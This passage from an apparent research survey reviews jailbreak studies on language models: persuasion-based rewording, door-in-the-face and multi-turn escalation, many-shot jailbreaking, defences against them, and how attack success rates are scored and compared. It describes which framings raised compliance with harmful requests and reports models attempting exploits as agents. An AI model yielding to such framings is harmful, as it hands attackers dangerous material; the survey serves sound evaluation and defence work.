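Zeng and colleagues (2024) listed forty persuasion techniques and used them to reword harmful requests, which raised attack success rates, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026). The largest controlled experiments came later, from the Wharton business school at the University of Pennsylvania. They tested seven principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was one of the researchers. The principles include authority, scarcity, social proof (the claim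 that many others do the same), commitment (getting agreement to something small first) and unity (appealing to a shared identity, such as family).

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on GPT-4o mini in 28,000 conversations. They asked the model either for something mild, an insult to the user, or for something dangerous, instructions for making restricted substances. They paired each persuasive prompt with a similar control prompt. In one pair, the user mentioned a recommendation from a famous AI developer in the persuasive prompt and from someone who knew nothing about AI in the control. Overall, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

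The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), dropped the insult and used six regulated substances. It tested three newer models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, 126,000 in total. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

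| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, persuasion | Substances, control | Substances, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% | 72% | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | 19% | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | 28% | 50% | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12% | 23% | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | 13% | 85% | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | 90% | 96% | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | 2% | 47% | 23% | 45% |

*Compliance rates. The insult figures are for GPT-4o mini in 2025, and the substance figures are averages over the three models in 2026.*

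Persuasion increased compliance with the dangerous requests for every principle on all three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The average gain was much smaller than in 2025. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, which publicised the study in July 2026, takes this as a sign that newer models are harder to sway. That may be right, but the researchers had also changed the requests.

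After a pilot, Meincke and colleagues chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes answered questions about. The 35.3% baseline therefore doesn't measure how often models answer drug questions in general. Choosing these substances makes an effect easier to detect, but leaves open whether persuasion works on requests that a model always refuses.

Compliance with the control prompts, which had no persuasive cue, ranged from 19% to 57% for the same substances and models, because each principle had its own control and the controls set different scenes. Judging by the published example, the control for commitment was just the direct request, and models complied with it 47% of the time. They complied less often with four of the persuasive prompts (authority, liking, reciprocity and unity). The experiment therefore shows that a persuasive cue increases compliance within a given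 scene, but not that the whole prompt works better than asking directly.

Small changes in wording also mattered. In one pair of prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time when a stranger asked and 66% when the model's "sister" asked, a much larger increase than the average for unity. Meincke and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to rank the principles.

#### Asking for less after a refusal

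In psychology, the door-in-the-face technique makes people more likely to grant a small request by having them refuse a larger one first. Jordan tested it on nine models with 60 mild questions, each asking which institution of a given type most deserved a particular criticism. Jordan first gave the model an exaggerated version designed to make it refuse, then asked the ordinary question. For comparison, Jordan also asked the ordinary question on its own and after a harmless factual question on the same topic. An answer counted as compliance only if two judge models agreed.

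| Target model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

The technique more than doubled compliance on Opus 5 but reduced it on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the last two, asking a harmless question first reduced compliance by about as much, so any earlier exchange may have been enough to cause the reduction.

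The gains did not extend to requests from standard test collections that the models had refused. None of the six models tested on these complied significantly more often, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 percentage points less often than when asked directly. Jordan attributes this to the refused requests asking for something usable, such as instructions or code, while the 60 questions only asked for an opinion. When Jordan reworded 265 refused requests to ask for an explanation of the topic instead, the models always complied with 263 of them. This is not a successful jailbreak, because the models were answering a safer question.

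### Requests spread over a conversation

In a multi-turn conversation, if $q_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$ and $r_t$ is the answer, then

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid q_1, r_1, \dots, q_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

where $M$ is the target model. A filter that checks only $q_t$ misses everything the earlier turns contribute. The last message might just ask for more detail on the previous answer, without a single harmful word.

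The model receives the earlier turns, but they can make it less likely to refuse. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *MT-JailBench* that by the time the harmful purpose becomes clear, the model may have accepted part of the user's framing or already produced some of the material.

Multi-turn attacks often have much higher success rates than single-turn ones, but few comparisons are fair. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* reports that people using multi-turn attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated single-turn attacks had beaten less than 10% of the time in earlier tests. The two results differ in the type of attacker as well as the number of turns.

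The technology company Cisco tested eight open-weight models for *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025). Each model received 1,024 single prompts and nearly 500 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the answers and so had several chances to succeed instead of one. The average success rate was in the low teens for single prompts and above 60% for conversations, according to Help Net Security's *How attackers use patience to push past AI guardrails*.

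In a later test of 15 hosted models, Cisco measured attack success rates of 2% to 65% for single prompts and 8% to 88% for conversations. The models ranked differently on the two kinds of test, so a model's resistance to single prompts does not reliably predict its resistance in conversation.

*MultiBreak* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. It took the harmful goals from a set of multi-turn attacks, used a program to write single-turn jailbreaks for the same goals, and compared the success rates with one attempt each. The multi-turn attacks still succeeded more often. However, a six-turn conversation counted as one attempt, and the two sets of prompts came from different sources, so they differed in more than the number of turns.

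Other comparisons are mixed. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) found that three models gave much more harmful answers when a simulated user spread a goal over several turns than when a single message stated the whole goal. However, the single message was a direct request rather than another jailbreak. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), whether the multi-turn method beat the single-turn one depended on the task and the target model, although later turns always revealed some new failures.

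Multi-turn attacks may not need separate turns. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) notes that attackers can compress the conversation into a single prompt. If so, part of the effect comes from the accumulated text rather than the back-and-forth.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues compared five automated multi-turn methods under the same conditions, allowing at most ten messages per request and counting an attack as successful only if all three judges agreed. Success rates ranged from 17.6% to 67.3% on GPT-4o and from 7.6% to 25.2% on GPT-5. The method named after the foot-in-the-door technique, which applies the commitment principle over many turns, had the lowest success rate on both models. Its success rate on GPT-4o had been 86.8% with its original judge and a higher message limit.

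The two best methods based each message on the model's previous answer, while the other three used messages planned in advance. This suggests that adapting to the model's answers matters at least as much as spreading the request over several messages.

### Many examples of compliance

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without further training, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model shown a few English words with their French translations can translate the next word. Many-shot jailbreaking uses the same ability, but the examples are a long invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another.

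The technique became practical as models gained larger context windows, which limit how much text they can take in at once. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) puts the size of these windows at about 4,000 tokens in early 2023 and at a million or more for some models a year later. In the accompanying paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues found that five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. For requests about subjects such as weapons and disinformation, the success rate was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens.

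The relation between the number of examples and success followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side gets smaller as the harmful answer becomes more likely. $C$ reflects how resistant the model is at the start, $\alpha$ is how quickly more examples reduce that resistance, and $K$ is the level at which the left side levels off. When $K$ is zero, each doubling of the number of examples shrinks the left side by the same proportion.

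Harmless tasks followed the same kind of law, which suggests that the jailbreak relies on ordinary in-context learning. Preventing the jailbreak might therefore make a model worse at learning from legitimate examples. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples, so they tended to need fewer.

Anil and colleagues first tried to stop the jailbreak with more training, including on many-shot prompts paired with safe answers. This raised $C$ but left $\alpha$ almost unchanged, so the jailbreak still worked with a longer prompt. Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better. For requests involving deception, with 205 examples in the prompt, adding warnings before and after it cut the success rate from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals at the start lowered the rate only to 54%. The researchers had not yet tested whether the warnings made the model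 less useful.

Later results for training are more encouraging. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks that ended in a safe answer. Adding more examples to an attack then had much less effect on the model, and in some tests it had none. The model also refused fewer harmless requests. But their longest attacks had about 48 examples, and they estimated that on one set of questions, around 256 might still be enough to jailbreak the model.

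*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent success rates for many-shot prompts and gradual escalation. The table shows its results on HarmBench.

| Target model | Many examples | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 57.0% |

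The many-shot figures are nominally for 32 examples, but elsewhere the paper gives Qwen's rate as 22.0% at 32 examples and 39.5% at 256. Either way, many-shot prompts did much worse on the two hosted models than on the open-weight ones, while escalation was fairly effective on all four. Success rates also depend on which requests are tested. On AdvBench, the same escalation method succeeded 100% of the time on GPT-4o.

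Chen and colleagues' defence adds one example of a refusal after the user's request. This cut the success rate of many-shot attacks to below 5% on all four models, and that of escalation attacks to zero. On Llama, placing the same example at the start of the prompt reduced many-shot success only from 63.5% to 58.0%, which may explain why refusal examples did so little in Anthropic's test. The zero rate in every escalation test is surprisingly good and needs replication, especially against attackers who know about the defence.

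### Where these families overlap with role-play

A user who claims to be a doctor is using persuasion by giving the model a reason to comply, and is also taking on a role. Strictly, a persona prompt gives the character to the model rather than the user, but one prompt can easily do both. A long story is role-play from the start, and becomes escalation if each scene moves closer to a harmful request. Many-shot prompts also convey a persona, though through examples rather than a description. Ackerman and Panickssery describe the invented dialogue as showing a "fake" assistant, and the model as responding as if it were that assistant.

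The Wharton commitment prompts combine even more techniques. The model answers an easier question about a related substance before receiving the real request, so the prompt escalates in two steps and contains one example of compliance. Merely having an earlier exchange probably doesn't explain the increase in compliance from 47% to 83%. In Jordan's experiment, a harmless earlier question reduced compliance on the same three models, although the requests were much milder.

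Researchers have separated the families of techniques mainly by holding one of them constant. Many of the Wharton prompts told the model that it was a chemistry student, and so did the control prompts. In the examples for authority and unity, only the identity of the person asking changed. The role-play therefore can't explain the gain from persuasion. Its own effect remains unknown because these pairs were not also tested without it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, tested persuasion with and without a persona.

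*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the length of a many-shot prompt mattered more than the content of its examples. Adding a role instruction also changed the results, even when the examples stayed the same, so a many-shot success rate may partly reflect that instruction.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues separated a conversation's overall strategy, which may include a persona, from the writing of each message. They compared using one fixed strategy with choosing a new one for every run. After enough runs, the two methods did about equally well, so varying the characters and scenarios does not seem necessary.

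A long conversation does not weaken refusal by itself either. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiment, models playing fictional characters refused harmful requests more often as the conversation went on. Those conversations did not build up to a harmful request, so escalation may be what weakens refusal in a long fiction. None of these studies compared the same escalating conversation with and without the fiction, which would show how much the fiction adds.

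## How success is scored, and when two success rates can be compared

To compare jailbreak techniques, researchers have to score the answers consistently. Early studies often counted any answer that did not open with a stock refusal as a success. Later studies used classifiers that detect harmful text, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that producing harmful text is different from fulfilling the request. An answer can be abusive without answering the question, or give dangerous instructions in polite language.

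### Successes that were no use to anyone

Yong and colleagues' Scots Gaelic translations drew harmful answers from GPT-4 43% of the time, and their paper showed the start of what looked like bomb-making instructions. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this result and read the full answers. Most were vacuous or incoherent, and those about explosives contained nothing anyone could act on. Several other techniques with high published success rates gave similar results.

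Their alternative, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 harmful requests and a judge. The judge is a language model that decides whether an answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose an answer is not a refusal and gets 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness. These become 0.5 and 1, so the answer scores 0.75. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that complies but gets the lowest rating on both scales. Much depends on the refusal decision, which is awkward for answers that open with a refusal and then comply, as some did in Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' persona tests.

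An average StrongREJECT score is not an attack success rate (ASR). A hundred answers that score 0.5 each have the same average as 50 perfect answers and 50 refusals. To get an ASR, researchers have to choose a score above which an answer counts as a success.

Souly and colleagues chose distinct requests for StrongREJECT. In AdvBench, by contrast, 24 of the 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, so a technique that works on bomb-making requests gets credit 24 times. Major providers prohibit the StrongREJECT requests, but a person with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour. The answers are therefore easy to check and safe to publish, but a high score does not show that the model told an attacker anything hard to find.

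To test the judge, the researchers paid five people to rate 1,361 answers, produced with 17 techniques on four models, by how fully each answer was jailbroken. They compared the median ratings with the scores of nine automated judges. The table shows six of the judges, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the techniques on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the reverse order.

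| Judge | Average overstatement | Average error | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT, GPT-4o-mini | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

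Checking for refusal phrases overstated success, and the techniques that ranked high by this measure tended to rank low with human raters. StrongREJECT was the most accurate judge, although the HarmBench classifier, which another team released at about the same time, came close.

The StrongREJECT formula has no term for harm, so its scores measure jailbreak success only if the requests are harmful. When *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) turned the scores into yes-or-no labels, between 66% and 99% of helpful answers to harmless prompts were labeled as successes. Researchers who use StrongREJECT with requests other than the set it comes with therefore have to check that those requests are harmful.

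### The jailbreak tax

Souly and colleagues suspected that many answers were useless because the techniques made the models less capable. This is hard to test on a safety-trained model, since the safety training may also cause poor answers. They therefore applied 37 techniques to Dolphin, an open-weight model trained not to refuse. They also gave GPT-4o 171 harmless multiple-choice questions with the techniques applied. In both experiments, the techniques that best prevented refusals in safety-trained models tended to reduce answer quality most.

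In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the loss using questions with known answers. Harmful requests rarely have known answers, and judging a bomb design takes an expert, so they made models refuse mathematics and biology questions, which are easy to mark. They used a system prompt that banned the subject, fine-tuned the model on refusals, or reworded arithmetic problems to involve things like counting bombs. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the reworded problems. Because the rewording itself might have made the problems harder, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

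They then used eight techniques to get around the refusals and compared the accuracy of the answers with that of the original model:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

If a model originally solves 90% of the problems and the jailbroken answers are right 45% of the time, the tax is 50%. The 45% is calculated only from answers the model didn't refuse to give, so a technique can have both a high success rate and a high tax.

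Several techniques made the model less accurate, and the size of the loss varied widely even among techniques with similar, often near-perfect, success rates. Many-shot prompts reduced accuracy only a little, while PAIR and TAP, the automated methods that keep rewriting a prompt, reduced it by up to 92% in mathematics. Because many-shot prompts could still recover the model's knowledge, the loss evidently came from the techniques and not from training the model to refuse.

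The 92% figure does not necessarily apply to harmful requests in general, because one mistake makes an arithmetic answer wrong, while instructions may still be usable if they are somewhat vague. Jailbreaks also seem to impair stronger models less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that they reduced the performance of Opus 4.6 much less than that of Haiku 4.5.

### Different judges, same answers

By 2026 researchers had many judges to choose from, and the choice could affect the measured success rate more than the technique did. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight judges with human labels on 1,040 answers from two Llama models attacked with computer-generated strings. People had labelled 48 of the answers as successes. The judges were reliable mainly on easy decisions. All eight agreed on 928 answers, but they split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes.

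| Judge | Successes missed | Other answers counted | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 4.6% |
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

*The ASRs follow from the counts.*

The moderation filter's attack success rate is the closest of the four to the human figure, but 45 of the 58 answers it counted as successes were not successes. The rates are close because its false positives and false negatives offset each other. Agreement on the overall rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge scores individual answers correctly.

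The ASR also depends on the cutoff for counting an answer as a success. With one judge that rated answers from 1 to 5, the ASR was 4.6% when ratings of 3 or more counted and 1.3% when only the top rating did.

General-purpose chat models can be especially inconsistent judges. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested three on 596 human-labeled answers. When they flagged an answer as harmful, they were right 81% to 94% of the time, but the share of harmful answers they caught ranged from 6% to 65%. The judge that caught only 6% would report less than a tenth of the true success rate. A classifier trained for the task caught 97%, but raised more false alarms than the best chat model.

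*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports an even larger spread. One automated attack had an ASR of 6% with a Qwen model as the judge and 88% with a Gemma model. The judge also guided the attack's search for a prompt, so the attacks differed as well as the scoring. Many automated techniques work this way, so their published rates can't be separated from the choice of judge.

A judge can also favour one technique over another. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight techniques on three small open-weight models with 50 AdvBench requests and scored the answers in three ways.

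| Technique | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

*Average ASR over the three models.*

Translation into low-resource languages ranked first of the eight techniques when scored by refusal phrases or by the classifier, and last when scored by the StrongREJECT criteria. The researchers read 50 of the Vicuna model's answers and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. The StrongREJECT scores are more believable for this technique, but they could also be wrong, because the judge was a different model from the one Souly and colleagues had validated and there were no human labels to check it against.

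### What a fair comparison requires

ASRs of 65% for one technique and 40% for another describe the results of two tests. Calling the first technique better is a claim about requests and answers outside those tests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for such a claim. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

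They compare this with a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the old drug are alive after three, we can't conclude that the new drug is better. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair because the time periods differ.

This is a looser standard than Hong and colleagues' rule that two results are directly comparable only when every component and relevant setting matches. Two teams could use different judges and still meet Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions if both judges apply the same definition of success and the teams correct for the judges' errors. Few published results include enough detail to do that, so the stricter rule is safer in practice.

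#### The number of attempts

An attack success rate usually isn't the share of attacks that succeed. Most studies report the share of *requests* for which at least one attempt succeeded, and that share grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. One team could correctly report 2% and another 64% for the same technique on the same model.

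The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success. If the 2% came from one request in 50 that always worked and 49 that never did, 50 attempts at each request would still give a 2% success rate. Converting a single-attempt rate into a many-attempt rate therefore requires knowing how the chance of success varies between requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in well-known papers. In 2023, Huang, Gupta and colleagues compared their own method, which varies the settings a model uses to generate text, with GCG, a computer search for gibberish strings. They reported ASRs of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG on a Llama 2 model. But their method produced 392 answers per request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while GCG got a single answer. If each answer had only a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts would produce at least one success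 98% of the time.

When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, the ASR for a single answer stayed near 20% under almost all the settings. The ASR for the best of 49 answers rose with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests, but raised it for others from almost zero to a small chance, which is often enough for at least one of 49 attempts to succeed.

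A technique and the direct request it is compared with should get the same number of attempts. Chu and colleagues compared 17 techniques, allowing each about 50 attempts per request, with direct requests that got one. On Llama 2 7B, direct requests succeeded 31% of the time, while the best technique reached 88% and most of the others less than 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests directly to this model 50 times each at a high temperature, and the ASR was 83%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the techniques' apparent advantage may have come from repeated attempts.

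Judge error may account for some of the 83%. In a similar test by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, Llama 2 answered each of 50 direct requests 100 times. The ASR was 100% when scored by refusal phrases and 50% when scored by the StrongREJECT criteria. With a single answer per request, both methods gave 0%.

Attempt limits can reverse a ranking as well. On Vicuna, an automated rewriting method that could generate up to 25 answers per request beat DeepInception, which got one, by 32 percentage points. When both could generate at most five, DeepInception won by 50. (The researchers had also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.)

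Researchers can also score success more strictly by requiring a prompt to work more than once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) varies the required number of successes from one to ten. Requiring more successes removes prompts that got through by luck. Neither rule is wrong, because they suit different uses. A single success is enough for someone who wants one answer and can recognise a good one, but a prompt that strangers will copy from a website has to work reliably.

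As with repeated attempts, results from different versions of a prompt can be combined in several ways. PAIR, for example, has three templates, based on role-play, logical appeal and authority. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting each version's success rate, the best and average rates, and the share of requests for which at least one version succeeded. Reporting only the last figure, as Panda and Rai seem to do for their 11 tones, makes each version look stronger than it is.

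#### Requests that are not harmful

Chu and colleagues' test set contained 160 requests that were supposed to break providers' usage policies. The adult content category included requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge for subscriptions. There is nothing wrong with answering these. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had singled out this category because jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban. The political lobbying questions in Shen and colleagues' tests probably had the same fault.

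A high direct-request ASR is a warning sign of such requests. Comparing a technique's ASR with the direct-request ASR can also show whether the technique backfires. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks lowered the rate of unsafe answers about sexual content from 20.3% to 17.7%.

#### Judge errors

Suppose the true success rate is $\alpha$. If the judge catches a share $t$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the expected measured rate is

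$$t\alpha + f(1 - \alpha)$$

If 5% of answers are harmful and a judge mislabels 10% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones, it correctly flags 4.5% of all answers as harmful and wrongly flags another 9.5%. The measured success rate is 14%, nearly three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the measured successes are harmless answers.

If a model never produced a harmful answer, the same judge would still give it an ASR of 10%. If the true rate were 50%, the judge's errors would cancel out and the measured rate would be right. An error rate that hardly mattered for the models of 2023 can therefore account for most of the measured ASR of a model that resists nearly every attack.

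If a team has measured $t$ and $f$ by checking the judge against human labels, it can correct the measured success rate by subtracting $f$ and dividing the result by $t - f$. Here that gives (14% − 10%) ÷ 80%, which is 5% again.

Correction matters most when the judge makes different errors on different models. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two models both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first model, it flags 76% of the harmful answers and 16% of the harmless ones, for a measured ASR of 46%. On the second, it flags 90% and 30%, for a measured ASR of 60%. The second model looks much less safe, though only the judge's errors differ. Another team saw this problem in practice when its judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of declining for a harmful answer but rarely made that mistake on other models.

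Gibberish strings sometimes confuse a model into writing nonsense. Some common judges flag that nonsense as harmful, so a failed attack can be counted as a success. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* leaves out the results for one category of attack because of a problem with its judge, a precaution that few other studies report.

Judge errors also add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless answers about 40% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the ASRs of several techniques fell considerably after a correction for false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

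### Which request the judge reads

Many judges read a request along with the answer to decide whether the answer fulfils the request. After a jailbreak, that request can be either the original harmful one or the prompt that the model actually received. Hong and colleagues tested how much the choice matters, using saved answers from Qwen3-8B to ABJAttack, a technique in which a second model turns the request into a role description. The researchers had tried four different second models, with 100 requests each. They gave the saved answers to the HarmBench judge twice, once with each version of the request.

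| What the judge read besides the answer | Answers judged harmful |
|---|---|
| The full jailbreak prompt | 83–94% |
| The original request | 3–18% |
| Nothing (a different judge) | 27–61% |

*Each range covers the four second models.*

The first two rates differed by 71 to 87 percentage points on the same set of answers, so the whole gap came from the scoring. This gap is larger than most of the differences researchers report between techniques.

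The likely reason is that the two versions ask for different things. An answer can do all that an elaborate prompt asks, such as analysing a character's motives, without reaching the harmful part of the original request. An answer can also contain something harmful other than what the user originally wanted, which may be why the result from the judge given only the answers fell in between. The original request is better for comparing techniques because it stays the same when the technique changes and is what the attacker wants answered.

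The problem is worst for role-play, where both the prompt and the answer may be fiction. Suppose a user asks for a scene in which a chemist explains a poison to an apprentice, and the model writes three paragraphs about bubbling flasks and the apprentice's nerves. The scene fulfils the prompt but contains no information about poisons. Another scene might contain a working recipe in its dialogue, and a judge that treats the text as fiction could miss it. Verdicts on fiction can therefore differ widely between scoring methods. On the same three models, DeepInception, the nested-story technique, had an ASR of 66% by refusal phrases, 37% by the StrongREJECT criteria and zero by the trained classifier.

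A character's voice can also mislead a judge. Souly and colleagues quote an answer that opens with a villain's laugh, swears, and says it will help, but then only repeats the request in fragments. Two of the judges they compared gave it full marks, and StrongREJECT gave it zero. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) also found that role-play text and other irrelevant material distort judges' verdicts, and that unhelpful answers were the most common reason jailbreaks failed.

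One remedy is to tell the judge what a real answer to each request would contain. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that their scoring systems lacked such criteria. Some newer judges break the request into weighted sub-questions, or first extract the relevant evidence from the answer and judge only that. Both methods should suit role-play, since the judge looks for particular facts in a story instead of forming an impression of it. But someone has to know what a correct answer contains, and few people know this for the most dangerous requests.

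### Checklist for reading a success rate

- How often did direct requests succeed, with the same judge and the same number of attempts?
- How many attempts did each request get, and did one success count?
- If the technique has several versions, is the figure for the best one, the average, or any of them?
- Would a full answer to each test request actually be harmful?
- Did an answer have to be specific and useful, or merely not a refusal, and what was the cutoff?
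- Did the judge read the original request, the jailbreak prompt, or only the answer?
- Did the researchers check the judge against human labels for this technique and this target model?

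## Why the same role-play works on some models and fails on others

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published a comparison of Chinese and American models. When testers applied one common jailbreaking technique to overtly malicious requests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of them and the US models to 8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested.

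When the same role-play works on one model and fails on another, the usual explanation is that the first model had weaker safety training. That could mean at least three things, and each must be measured differently.

| Weakness | How to measure it | What a persona can add |
|---|---|---|
| Missing refusals | The direct-request ASR is high | Little, because most requests already succeed |
| Brittle refusals | The direct-request ASR is low, but the ASR is high once the request is reframed | A great deal |
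| Eroded refusals | The direct-request ASR rises after someone fine-tunes the model | It depends on how many refusals are left |

NIST's summary doesn't report how often the model complied with direct requests, so the 94% could mean that it lacked refusals, that its refusals were easy to bypass, or some of both. The announcement also has a political purpose and quotes the US Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". Later tests by others support the finding for DeepSeek, but not for every Chinese model.

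### Missing refusals

A persona has little to add to a model that rarely refuses. The change it makes to the attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{persona}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{direct}} = \text{induced harm} - \text{suppression}$$

where induced harm is the share of requests that the model answers safely when asked directly and harmfully with the persona, and suppression is the share for which the reverse happens. Induced harm cannot exceed $1 - \text{ASR}_{\text{direct}}$, because only requests that failed when asked directly can start to succeed. Suppression can be as large as $\text{ASR}_{\text{direct}}$. On Dolly, in Shen and colleagues' tests, a jailbreak had at most 14.3 points to gain and 85.7 to lose.

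Some capable new models still fail to refuse some harmful requests, especially when they work as agents. One example is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or from attacking a simulated company network. The testers did not need a character or a story to get it to try. It completed the whole 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts.

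A model can refuse some kinds of request and not others. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested another Chinese open-weight model on 30 questions about cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, but it refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks it carried out as an agent. Security researchers write exploits for legitimate reasons, so a developer might allow this deliberately. Either way, the model's refusals seem to depend on the user stating a malicious purpose.

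GLM-5.2 also shows that public jailbreaks don't work on every open-weight model. CAISI tried 30 of them on the cyber questions and kept the most effective one for each target model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the questions, and the best jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in its answers. But it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did, with or without a jailbreak. CAISI nonetheless considered it potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

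### Refusals that hold only for plain requests

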